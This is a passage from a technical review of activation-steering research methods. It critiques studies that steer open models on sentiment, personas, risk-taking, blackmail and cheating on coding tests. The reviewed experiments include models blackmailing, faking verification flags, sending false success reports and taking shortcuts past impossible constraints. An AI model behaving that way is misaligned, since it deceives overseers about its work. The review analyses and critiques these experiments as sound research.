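*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that changing only three attention heads controlled persona and style, with much less loss of coherence than changing the residual stream. Editing so few heads could also make a necessity test more precise, provided the prompt acts through those heads.

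Editing only the obviously relevant tokens, such as the emotional words in a test of sentiment, can miss part of a direction's effect. Tigges and colleagues found that models gather information about sentiment at commas, full stops and nouns such as "movie", which have no sentiment of their own. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on real film reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%.

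### Strength

A push of 3 means nothing without a scale. The toy activation has length √5 = 2.24, so adding 3v is a change of 134% of its length, which would wreck most models. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, set the strength relative to each token's activation:

h′ = h + η‖h‖v

with η at 1%, 2.5% or 5%. At 5%, the toy projection rises from 2 to 2.11. They steered two small Qwen 2.5 models along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. In the larger model, the gap between the log probabilities of the two labels moved by 0.24, 0.60 and 1.21 at the three strengths. The response was almost exactly proportional, which suggests that the pushes were still small enough not to disrupt the model.

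Those figures are for a direction from which Khan and colleagues had removed the main component of neutral text. Without this removal, a push of the same length had less than a quarter of the effect (0.28 at 5%). Directions with the same name can therefore have very different effects at the same strength.

*Under Pressure* (2026) adds a fixed 4 units along the direction at the last token, in a pilot with four prompts. A fixed amount is hard to compare across models because their activations differ greatly in size. Lu and colleagues instead scale their steering to the average activation length at the chosen layer, measured on ordinary conversations.

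When explaining a prompt effect, it is most useful to measure the size of an edit relative to the shift the prompt itself causes. In the first toy example, a reworded prompt raised the projection from 2.0 to 2.6. Adding 3v is five times that shift, so even a large change in behaviour would be weak evidence about what the rewording did. Resetting doesn't require choosing a size, because the prompt determines it.

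### Template, precision and code

Instruction-tuned models expect a chat template, which marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the answer begin. Khan and colleagues extracted their directions from raw text but tested them inside the template, where they edited only the tokens of the text being classified. Using the template for both steps is safer, since a direction extracted from raw text may fit chat-formatted text less well.

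The template also affects which token to measure. Poonia and Jain ended their prompts with the start of the model's reply, "The best answer is", so that the next token had to be a letter. Khan and colleagues point out that "positive" with a leading space is a different token from "positive" without one. A researcher who measures the wrong token may find a probability close to zero and miss the effect.

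Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, can change the vectors considerably, as Jeong found with emotion vectors in Llama and Mistral. All parts of an experiment should therefore use the same version of the model. *Under Pressure* measured behaviour through Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, but read activations from a separate copy in the Transformers library. Ollama's standard downloads are usually quantised, so the activations may differ slightly from those that produced the behaviour.

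The number format also matters. Xu found that Qwen 2.5 produced invalid values in float16 because some activations were too large for the format. Switching to bfloat16, which takes up the same space but allows much larger numbers, solved the problem.

Most of the code a researcher needs already exists. Lu and colleagues have published code for the Assistant Axis, Poonia and Jain have published code for patching between roles, and Xu has published the scripts for all the experiments described here. Khan and colleagues used NNsight, a library for reading and editing activations. For emotion vectors in Gemma 4, *SteerLLM*, by the developer DevMaxC, provides a full set of scripts, from writing the stories to steering choices between activities. Its default model is a download of about 10 GB. Layer 7 was the best layer there for recognising emotions, but it isn't necessarily the best for steering.

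These programs mostly work through hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer produces its output and can replace that output. Hooks fail silently if they attach to the wrong layer or miss some of the generated tokens. Che and Li use two checks that catch many such mistakes. They run an edit that should change nothing, such as setting a projection to its current value, and confirm that the output stays the same. After a real edit, they measure the projection again to see whether it reached the target value.

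## Controls and the errors that imitate a result

An edit can reach its target value and still change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, if a researcher adds the permission direction to Qwen3.5-4B while it is trying to use the broken tool, the model may give up more often. The edit may have led the model to treat stopping as allowed, or it may have damaged the model so much that it can no longer write a valid command. Readers can often use the published results to tell which happened, starting with what the steered model wrote.

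### General disruption

A large intervention moves an activation away from the values that later layers were trained to process. This disrupts the model, so behaviour that needs several correct steps, such as blackmail, becomes rarer, and behaviour that results from the disruption itself, such as stopping, becomes more common.

Incoherent text is the clearest sign that steering is too strong. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) steered open models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. At the highest strength, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent. Incoherent responses don't contain the targeted wrong answer, so the model looked harder to steer than a fine-tuned version that stayed fluent.

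With the broken tool, garbled text could instead inflate the result. Suppose 25 of 100 steered runs end without another command, compared with 10 of 100 unsteered runs. If 12 of the 25 end in garbled text and none of the 10 do, no longer counting those 12 as stops shrinks the effect from 15 percentage points to 3.

Dropping the bad outputs only partly solves the problem, because the remaining responses are no longer a fair sample when steering itself causes the exclusions. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four open models with seven to eight billion parameters and excluded 12 of 288 matched sets of responses because at least one response in each never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from steering away from refusal and five from steering towards hallucination. A study should therefore report how many responses it dropped in each condition.

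A steered model can lose ability while still writing fluently. Raj chose one group of settings to lower accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks, but accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems still fell by 10 points on average. With only 64 problems, the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. A capability check should therefore resemble the main task. For the broken-tool task, that means asking the steered model to use a working tool.

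The other control is to add a different vector of the same length. A random vector is the easiest choice, but outperforming it is weak evidence that a vector is specific to its task. On the scale that Shih and colleagues used, the past-tense vector in Qwen scored 54% and a random vector of the same length scored 18%. But a vector for a different task, rescaled to that length, did at least as well, scoring between 61% and 67%, so the gap over the random vector did not show that the past-tense vector was specific. In Llama, by contrast, the translation vector scored 82% and no comparison vector exceeded 9%.

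Raj used two stricter controls as well as random directions. The first swaps the two sides of each contrast pair with probability one half before averaging, which removes the concept but keeps the texts. The second scales a random direction until it disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Over 109 settings, the real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 points in the intended direction, while the effects of all three controls were near zero.

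Raj drew 20 control directions of each kind per setting. The chance of the real vector beating all 20 by luck is 1/21, or 4.8%. Reducing that chance to 1% for a single setting requires 99 control directions.

### Strength and sign

Damage depends mostly on the size of a push, while the effect of a concept should reverse when the push does. Let b be the score without steering, and s₊ and s₋ the scores when steering towards and away from the concept. Then

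sign-dependent part = (s₊ − s₋) / 2

shared part = (s₊ + s₋) / 2 − b

Raj had the models write free-text answers to 24 prompts per behaviour. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 with the condition hidden. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas to the average scores.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards | Sign-dependent part | Shared part |
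|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The sycophancy vector behaves as its name suggests, but the hallucination vector made the models hallucinate more by the same amount whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it. A researcher who steered only towards hallucination would have reported that the vector worked. The comparison is approximate because Raj chose the steering strength for each direction separately, and the two strengths weren't always equal.

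*Persona Vectors in Games* reports a similar anomaly. Without steering, Qwen 2.5-7B gave away an average of $15 out of $100 in the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much to share. Adding an altruism vector at strength 3 raised this to $55. But steering away from altruism at strengths beyond −2 also raised offers, in both this game and the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can reject the split. The paper suggests that selfishness may have its own direction. Disruption is at least as likely an explanation, since at extreme strengths the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or gave reasons that didn't match its choice. Testing random vectors of the same lengths would help distinguish between these explanations.

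Testing a single steering strength would not reveal any of this, so a study should report several strengths on each side of zero, including at least one no larger than the shift the prompt itself causes. An effect that appears only where fluency has begun to fail is weak evidence of what the prompt does.

### Settings chosen on the test data

A researcher who tries 20 layers at five steering strengths has 100 chances to find an effect. If steering does nothing and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the best of 100 independent settings will still appear to have an effect of about 12 points. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the inflation is smaller in practice. An effect may be inflated in this way if it shrinks on new prompts, or if it appears at one layer but not at the layers on either side.

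The control is to split the data. Raj built each vector from one set of examples, chose the layer and strength on other sets, and fixed both before the final test. The behavioural effect was 12.5 points during selection and 12.4 on new questions.

Under the strictest limit on side effects, a loss of at most 1 percentage point on each benchmark, 24 settings other than "no steering" passed selection. On new questions, 23 of them kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 met the limit again. Raj notes that some of the failures may be due to sampling noise, because the rule uses the lower end of a confidence interval. Noise probably also helped some of the 24 pass the first time.

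### Scoring errors

Most studies of free text use a language model as the judge, and steering can change what the judge responds to without changing what the steered model decides. *Persona Vectors in Games* recorded both the judge's ratings and the model's decisions. In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay a player who lost $100 because of it. When the strength of the altruism vector was raised from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the payments rose by only 50%.

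In the Trust Game, the model had to decide how much money to send to a player who had betrayed it before. With a stronger forgiveness vector, it wrote more about rebuilding confidence and the judge rated it as more forgiving, but it sent less money, often around $30, as a cautious first step. Anyone who read only the ratings would have concluded that the vector makes the model act more forgivingly.

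The judge there was GPT-4.1-mini, which had also scored the examples used to build the vectors. The forgiveness vector may therefore partly represent language that this judge scores as forgiving. A second judge from another developer would be a useful check.

A high rate of agreement with human raters doesn't rule out a false effect. Imagine that 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic both with and without steering, and that the judge catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other answers without steering and 20% with it, because the steered text is more effusive. The measured rates are then

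without steering: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%

with steering: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 34%

The judge is right 88% of the time overall, but its errors differ between conditions, so the study reports a 12-point effect that doesn't exist. Human raters should therefore check a separate sample from each condition, without knowing which condition an answer came from. Measuring an outcome that needs no judgement, such as dollars sent or commands issued, is better still.

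In multiple-choice tests, a steering vector may simply favour a particular label, whichever answer it stands for. When Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed with the same label.

### Floors and ceilings

*Gemotions*, a self-published replication of Anthropic's emotion study on the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each of four conditions. It used a 4-bit version of the model and steered at layer 40 of 60 with a strength of 0.05. The intervals in the table are based on the 100 runs per condition.

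| Steering | Blackmail | Difference from no steering, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards calm | 82% | −4 (−14 to 6) |
| None | 86% | n/a |
| Towards desperate | 89% | +3 (−6 to 12) |
| Away from calm | 91% | +5 (−4 to 14) |

Every interval includes zero. The largest gap, 9 points between the two calm conditions, has an interval from about −0.4 to 18. A test of all four rates together gives p = 0.25. The rates fall in the predicted order, with calm below the baseline and the other two above it, but chance alone would produce that order one time in twelve. Reliably detecting a rise from 86% to 91% would take about 630 runs per condition.

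Dejan AI's account of its replication, *Do All Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, treats the differences as real and concludes that removing calm has a stronger effect than adding desperation. That conclusion rests on two runs in 100. The four conditions included no random vector, so even a significant difference could have come from disrupting the model.

Dejan AI also points out that a baseline of 86% leaves little room for a rise, but a large effect would still have been visible. In Claude, desperation raised blackmail from 22% to 72%, an increase of 2.2 in log odds. The same increase from 86% would give 98%. In Gemma, the log odds increased by 0.28, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.1. The high baseline can't explain the weak effect of calm, because the rate could have fallen by up to 86 points. The data can't show whether Gemma responded to these vectors at all, but if a strength of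 0.05 means the same size of push in both studies, its response was much weaker than Claude's.

An outcome measure can also be insensitive because a model's answers to most items don't vary. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave steered models the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters with parties. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers didn't vary on 89% of the items, and Gemma 2 9B's didn't vary on 95%. If steering moved each of Qwen's remaining answers by 10 points, the average over the whole questionnaire would move by only 1.1 points. A null result from either model would therefore be better evidence that the questionnaire is insensitive than that the vectors have no effect.

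Only Mistral 7B varied enough to be informative. Pleasant emotions moved its answers to the left and unpleasant ones moved them to the right, but its ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions, so a study that recorded only the ranking would have missed the effect.

A pilot without steering can catch these problems early. The researcher can then pick prompts on which the behaviour occurs perhaps 20% to 80% of the time.

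### The positive control

A null result may only mean that the edit failed, even when the model's answers had room to move. Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector for the contrast between duty-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. In Mistral, it shifted the model's stance on moral dilemmas in the predicted direction (p = 0.011), and the shift grew steadily with the vector's strength. Because the vector worked on moral dilemmas, its lack of a similar effect on the political answers is informative. In Gemma, the same kind of vector had no effect even on the moral dilemmas, so the Gemma results support no conclusion about politics.

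The second outcome should need an edit of about the same size as the first. If a vector makes a model sound formal at strength 1, that is little evidence that the same strength is enough to test the model's decisions, which may be harder to change. Null results like Walsh and Barkett's, on risk-taking after a loss, should also be checked by asking what else the vector could change at the strengths they used.

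### Averages that hide reversals

A result that passes all these checks shows only that a vector controls the behaviour on average. Steering can still have the opposite effect on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, and every type worked on average. But steering made the targeted answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. They compared logits, so the reversals aren't due to random sampling.

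If a direction carries a prompt's effect, steering with it should change the same answers that the prompt changed. Matching averages don't show this, because a prompt and a vector could each raise a behaviour by 15 points on entirely different questions. Once both have been tested, comparing them item by item requires no further runs, but few studies report this comparison.

Braun and colleagues found fewer reversals when the differences within contrast pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes overlapped less along the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no relation between the size of the mean difference and how well steering worked. Both findings can be right because a large difference in means may still be small relative to the spread within each class.

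*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors for more steerable behaviours need fewer examples to stabilise. But a stable vector can still be unreliable. With 200 or more examples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector from every sample (a cosine similarity above 0.99), yet steering moved the answers to many questions in the wrong direction.

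### Different vectors with the same effect

Braun and colleagues' seven types of prompt produced vectors with cosines as low as 0.07, yet these steered about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how this can happen. For a small push v, the change in the model's output is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the later layers respond. If those layers ignore some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

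J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, as does v plus any multiple of v₀. Successful steering therefore can't identify one vector as the model's own representation of a concept.

Their experiments support a weaker claim than the argument does. They steered Llama and Qwen towards traits such as politeness, then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifiers that scored the text for the trait found little difference. But in Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the formality vector moved the next-token logits by 40.9, almost as far as the steering itself had (43.7), so the outputs did change in ways the classifiers don't measure. The proof also treats the ignored directions as the same for every prompt, which need not be true.

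The argument still matters for prompt effects, as a toy case shows. Let behaviour depend only on the first of two coordinates, and let the prompt move the activation by (1, 0). The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) steer equally well. Now run the necessity test on each. With (2, 0), the reset removes the whole prompt effect. With (2, 5), it removes

(1, 0) · (2, 5) / (2² + 5²) × 2 = 4/29

or 14% of it. Steering can't separate the two vectors, but the necessity test can, which is a good reason to run it.

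Nearly identical vectors can also behave differently. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces unreliable steering to a few directions to which the model is extremely sensitive. These directions typically account for 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, and the paper reports that removing them makes steering much more robust. Removing 5% leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is √0.95, or about 0.97. So a cosine, high or low, doesn't establish whether two vectors have the same effect. None of these tests establishes what a vector should be called, which was Peiris's objection to the emotion vectors.

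### Models that detect or resist steering

A model may also react to the intervention itself. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added concept vectors to seven open models and asked each model whether anything had been injected. Without special training, the models reported an injection in 0% to 8% of trials. After fine-tuning, the best model did so 95.5% of the time, with no false alarms. The five models tested on factual questions were nevertheless easier to steer to a wrong answer after fine-tuning, by 4 to 25 points.

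Resistance can occur without any such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering them towards an unrelated topic. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with remarks like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question while the steering continued. It restarted in 7.4% of responses, and both restarted and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Four other judge models gave much the same results as the main judge.

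A correction rate of 3.8% is too low to hide a large steering effect, though McKenzie and colleagues counted only corrections that the model put into words. If the result is positive, text after a restart may reflect the model's recovery from a strange push, and an ordinary prompt may never trigger that recovery. If the result is null, a score for the whole response may have averaged an early effect with a later correction. Counting restarts in every condition and scoring the text before and after them separately addresses both problems.

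### Checklist for a positive result

- The steered text is coherent and in the right format, and the study gives the number of failed runs in each condition.
- Random vectors and vectors for unrelated concepts, at the same length, have much smaller effects.
- Opposite signs have opposite effects at several strengths, including strengths no larger than the prompt's own shift.
- The researchers fixed the layer, strength and sign before they looked at the test prompts.
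- Recorded actions, or raters who don't know the condition, confirm the judge's scores with and without steering.
- Steering changes the same items that the prompt changed.
- Holding the direction at its unprompted value shrinks the prompt effect. Without this test, the study has shown control but not mechanism.

### Checklist for a null result

- The prompt effect occurs in this exact model, with this wording and chat format.
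- A new measurement after the edit confirms that the projection reached its target.
- The edit covers enough layers and tokens to stop later layers from recovering the information from the prompt.
- The outcome had room to move in the predicted direction.
- As a positive control, the same edit at the same strength changed a second outcome that it ought to change.
- The confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter.
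- The average doesn't hide opposite changes on different items, or an early effect that the model later corrected.

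## Studies that went from prompt to intervention

Four studies from 2026 started with a difference between prompts, found something related to it in the activations of an open-weight model, and then edited those activations. None meets every item on either checklist. We can judge how far each one gets by asking what the prompt changed, what the researchers could read from the activations, what the intervention changed, and what follows from the answers.

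### Open and settled losses in Gemma 3 4B

Walsh and Barkett started from the economic finding that people tend to take more risk when they are losing on a bet that is still open, because a win could cancel the loss, and less risk once they have paid up. Walsh and Barkett described such outcomes to 25 models and asked each for its next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and for a risk level from 1 to 5.

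The descriptions changed the answers, but larger settled losses led to higher wagers than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what people do. These results pool all 25 models. Walsh and Barkett give no separate estimate for Gemma 3 4B, so it isn't clear that Gemma showed an effect that a direction could explain.

They computed the direction at layer 18 as a difference of means over 756 training pairs of settled and open outcomes. It separated the two less well on the prompts that asked for wagers, ranking 80.6% of 324 pairs correctly, compared with 91.1% on the main held-out set. The average gap between the two prompts in a pair also fell, from 413 to 137.

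Projections on the direction also predicted wagers at first, with wagers 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in projection. But when Walsh and Barkett controlled for features such as the topic and the amount at stake, the figure fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the gap in projection was almost unrelated to the gap in wagers (r = 0.072) or in risk ratings (r = 0.001). These low correlations are weaker evidence against an effect on wagers than they look, because the direction could work like a switch. If any settled outcome had the same effect on the wager, a larger gap in projection wouldn't produce a larger gap in wagers.

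They then steered the model on 648 prompts. Positive pushes are towards "settled".

| Push | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

Wagers rose slightly whether Walsh and Barkett added the vector or subtracted it. At a strength of 50, the rises were 7.24 and 11.80 francs respectively. The part of the effect that depends on direction is (7.24 − 11.80) / 2 = −2.3 francs, and the part common to both directions is 9.5 francs, so most of this small effect has nothing to do with settled versus open. A random vector might have done the same, but they don't report trying one.

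The risk ratings fall steadily from the first row to the last, which is the direction expected from the human data. But the total drop is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and without confidence intervals it could easily be noise. Walsh and Barkett rely on every median change being zero, but a median can stay at zero even if nearly half the answers move the same way. I consider the wager result a reasonable null and the risk result undecided. About a quarter of the prompts also dropped out because the model's answers didn't contain two usable numbers.

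It is also hard to tell how strong the pushes were. The steering code adds multiples of a direction of length 1. If the reported projections use that direction too, the natural gap on the wager prompts is 137, so a push of 150 slightly exceeds it and a push of −50 covers about a third. If the projections instead use the raw difference vector v, the average gap on the training pairs, 417, equals ‖v‖². Then

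‖v‖ = √417 = 20.4

and the natural gap is 137 / 20.4 = 6.7 in the units of the steering code. Every push would be at least seven times too large. The first reading seems more likely, since Gemma's activations are very large, but Walsh and Barkett don't say which is right.

They argue that weak steering can't explain the null result, because a push of −50 should then have produced at least a small effect in the opposite direction. I don't find this convincing. If the pushes were too weak, noise would hide an effect in either direction.

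### Why the positive control doesn't settle it

The positive control was meant to show whether steering could change anything. Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma the same scenarios and asked it to label each one REALIZED (settled) or PAPER (open). Without steering, it chose REALIZED 14.0% of the time. Steering by +100 raised this to 19.8%, and steering by −100 lowered it to 12.0%.

Both changes have the expected sign, but even the larger one amounts to fewer than 40 of the 648 scenarios. This leaves two explanations for the null result on wagers:

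- **The model doesn't use the representation for wagers.** Gemma may register whether a loss is settled, then choose a number from habit or from the amounts in the prompt. Walsh and Barkett favour this explanation.
- **The intervention doesn't work.** They edited one layer at the last token. Later tokens and layers can recover the original information from the rest of the prompt, as happened with Xu's personas.

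This control can't rule out the second explanation, because Gemma's labels barely depended on whether the loss was settled. Its accuracy without steering was 52.0%, and guessing gives 50%. If a model doesn't base its answer on the scenario, changing how it represents the scenario may not change the answer, however well the edit works. A better control would show that the same edit changes a judgement that clearly depends on whether the loss is settled. The control also used a slightly different direction, computed from all the pairs, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.

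Failed steering wouldn't establish the first explanation anyway. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a signal that could be read from medical language models, but fixed steering with it didn't correct their errors. Erasing the signal still lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the models were probably using it or something entangled with it.

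### Pressure or permission in Qwen 3.5

In *Under Pressure*, Rana Muhammad Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B four coding tasks with impossible constraints, such as summing a list of any length in constant time. After the first attempt, the model received its test results and one of eight follow-up messages, then a short closing prompt. Usman tested each message 20 times, five times on each task.

The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the final answer contained words that suggest a shortcut, contained words that suggest honesty, or passed every hidden test. The last column gives the distance at the final layer between the average activation for that message and the average for the calm message.

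| Message | Gist | Shortcut words | Honesty words | Passed hidden tests | Distance from calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | The constraint can't be met; be truthful | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity | Why can't the constraint be met? | 0 | 6 | 0 | 34.8 |
| Encouragement | You're doing well; stay honest | 0 | 4 | 5 | 24.6 |
| Shame | Others managed this; don't fail again | 0 | 2 | 7 | 24.3 |
| Approval | Senior leaders are watching | 0 | 0 | 9 | 39.2 |
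| Threat | The project may be cut; only visible tests count | 2 | 2 | 9 | 27.8 |
| Urgency | The system is down; make it work on the visible inputs | 3 | 3 | 8 | 41.0 |
| Pressure | Only visible tests count; a shortcut is fine | 11 | 0 | 5 | 24.1 |

The contrast between 11 of 20 and 0 of 20 is far too large to be chance. But the pressure message includes the words "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so it changes permission as well as tone. Santana and Vico's kind message had the same problem. In the full table, shortcut words appear only after the three messages that tell the model to care about the visible tests or inputs. The shame and approval messages, which apply emotional pressure without mentioning the tests, produced none. Permission and task information could therefore explain the whole pattern. Usman also concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than stress.

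The scoring also counts phrases that appear in the prompts themselves. "Visible tests" and "narrow shortcut" count as signs of a shortcut, and both occur only in the pressure message, so a model that merely repeated those instructions would count as taking a shortcut. Similarly, "cannot" and "general case" count as signs of honesty and occur in the calm and curiosity messages, which have the two highest honesty scores.

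A measure that doesn't depend on wording gives a weaker result. Usman calls a run overfit if the code passes all the visible tests but not all the hidden ones. This happened in 3 of 20 runs under pressure, 1 under approval and none in the other conditions. A difference between 3 and 0 could easily be due to chance.

The difference between approval and calm is clearer on the hidden tests. The code passed all of them in 9 runs under approval and 1 under calm. No program can meet the constraints in general, so most of the successful code presumably ignored them, for example by using a loop to add up the list. The messages may have changed whether the model tried to write working code or explained why it couldn't, which is a different behaviour from cheating on the visible tests.

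### What the activations add

Urgency moved the activations furthest but produced shortcut words in only 3 runs, while pressure moved them least and produced them in 11. Usman takes this as evidence that the size of an internal change doesn't predict its effect on behaviour. That is probably true in general, but these measurements don't establish it, because the ranking isn't reliable. Usman also reports a distance of 34.2 for pressure, apparently from a separate set of runs with the same model, which would put it fourth of seven instead of last, at about 24.

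The readings come from the last token of the model's final answer, after the model has chosen what to write. Answers were limited to 220 tokens, so some may have been cut off, and the distance could partly reflect how an answer ends. The distance stays below 2.5 at every layer except the last, where it jumps more than tenfold. A change of scale just before the output could cause that jump.

Usman then steered both the 0.8B model and a 2B version along the direction from calm to pressure, using four questions with two options each. Option B was always the shortcut.

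| Model | Pushed towards calm | No steering | Pushed towards pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 27.2% | 15.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 44.8% | 51.8% | 58.7% |

The larger model chose the shortcut more often when pushed towards pressure, as expected, and the smaller model chose it less often. Usman suggests that larger models may be easier to steer in a meaningful way, but also that four questions may be too few. There is a simpler explanation. After the final layer, the model has almost nothing left to compute. It compares the activation h with one vector for each possible token, u_A for "A" and u_B for "B", to get their scores. Ignoring a final rescaling, adding 4v changes the gap between the scores to

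(u_B − u_A) · (h + 4v) = (u_B − u_A) · h + 4(u_B − u_A) · v

The last term is the same for every question because it depends on whether v happens to point more towards the letter B than the letter A, not on the content of the options. Steering at the final layer is therefore close to adding a fixed preference for one letter, and the sign of that preference could easily differ between two models. Swapping the labels on half the questions would test this, as would steering at a middle layer, where the model still has to use the changed activation to reach an answer.

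The push was at least modest, since a strength of 4 is 12% of the reported distance between pressure and calm in the smaller model and 22% in the larger one. So the study shows that the messages affected the answers, but it provides little evidence about whether an internal direction was responsible.

### Detecting and suppressing cheating in Gemma 2 2B

An independent researcher submitted *Emotion steering moves cheat* as a post to the forum LessWrong. The forum's automated system rejected it under a rule against text written with a language model's help, so it hasn't had much outside scrutiny. But it has more controls than most of the published studies here, and the researcher released the prompts, vectors and labelled responses.

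In each scenario, the model plays a coding assistant on its eighth and last attempt to fix a failing test, under threat of replacement if it fails again. It can cheat in one of four ways: setting a variable that marks the solution as verified, copying a cached answer, sending a false report of success to a server, or inserting a passing result into a database.

The calm and confident vectors come from stories, and the authorisation vector comes from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without permission. All three are differences of means at layer 17. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model cheated, and the sign-dependent and shared parts of each effect.

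| Way to cheat | Vector | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards | Sign-dependent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Calm and confident | 4 | 26 | 44 | 20 | −2 |
| Cached answer | Calm and confident | 0 | 46 | 8 | 4 | −42 |
| False report | Authorisation | 20 | 65 | 72 | 26 | −19 |
| Variable | Authorisation, from new stories | 34 | 76 | 66 | 16 | −26 |
| Database | Authorisation | 7 | 12 | 7 | 0 | −5 |

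The first row shows the post's main result, which is what a working vector should produce. In the second row, steering with the same vector in either direction nearly eliminated cheating, which looks like the effect of disruption, or at least of something other than calm and confidence. The author acknowledges that the effect of emotion depends on the scenario.

It's also unclear which emotion matters in the first row. Calm alone had almost no effect there (28%, 26% and 22%). The larger effect may come from confidence, but the calm and confident vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.88. If the author added them at equal lengths, the combined vector would be √(2 + 2 × 0.88) = 1.94 times as long as either one, so the larger effect may come partly from stronger steering.

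The authorisation vector has better support. In seven of ten comparisons, with 100 runs per setting, cheating was significantly more common with a positive push than with a negative one. The model also completed every run of a harmless control task at every strength. This check is needed because steering can reduce cheating by breaking the model. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, removing a supposed decision direction cut blackmail from 67% to zero, but the share of coherent responses also fell from 100% to zero. One harmless task is still limited evidence that the authorisation vector leaves the model's other abilities intact.

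### Why suppression may have failed

The author also trained probes to predict cheating. Probes that read the activation at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 in ordinary cross-validation. When the author held out an entire condition, meaning one combination of scenario and steering, the AUROC fell to 0.49 to 0.52, which is chance. The probes had learned to recognise the condition, which predicted cheating because some conditions produce more of it than others. They hadn't detected anything about the decision to cheat. This is the most useful result in the post, and the test is easy to repeat.

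For the intervention, the author instead used probes trained on the model's responses. Subtracting a probe's direction from every token's activation at layer 20 had no consistent effect. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, judged the same responses.

| Condition | Change in cheating, judged by Sonnet | Change in cheating, judged by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Variable, no emotion steering | −10 | 0 |
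| Variable, steered towards calm and confident | +3 | −30 |
| Cached answer, steered towards calm and confident | +7 | +2 |
| Average | 0 | −9 |

The study concludes that its results rule out a large, consistent reduction. Sonnet's judgements more or less support that conclusion, but Opus's don't. The study puts the uncertainty on each change at 20 to 25 points either way, so the average of three changes is uncertain by about 13 points, and the interval based on Opus's judgements runs from about −22 to +4. For comparison, a negative push along the authorisation vector lowered cheating by 21 points on average in the seven comparisons where that vector worked.

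The post attributes the contrast to the difference between adding a vector and suppressing one, but a negative push is also a subtraction, and it worked. The two experiments also used different vectors. The successful ones were differences of means from stories, at layer 17, while the unsuccessful ones were probe weights from responses, at layer 20.

I think the use of probes is the most likely explanation, because probes often find directions that predict a behaviour but have little influence on it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effects on later layers. This improved steering in Gemma models by a median of 118%. Across all the models tested, median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features chosen partly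 for how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the features most aligned with the probe. Subtracting a difference of means at layer 20, or adding the probe direction at layer 17, would show whether the same applies to cheating.

The judges are a further source of doubt. They disagreed on 28 of 100 responses about whether the model had cheated. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

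κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

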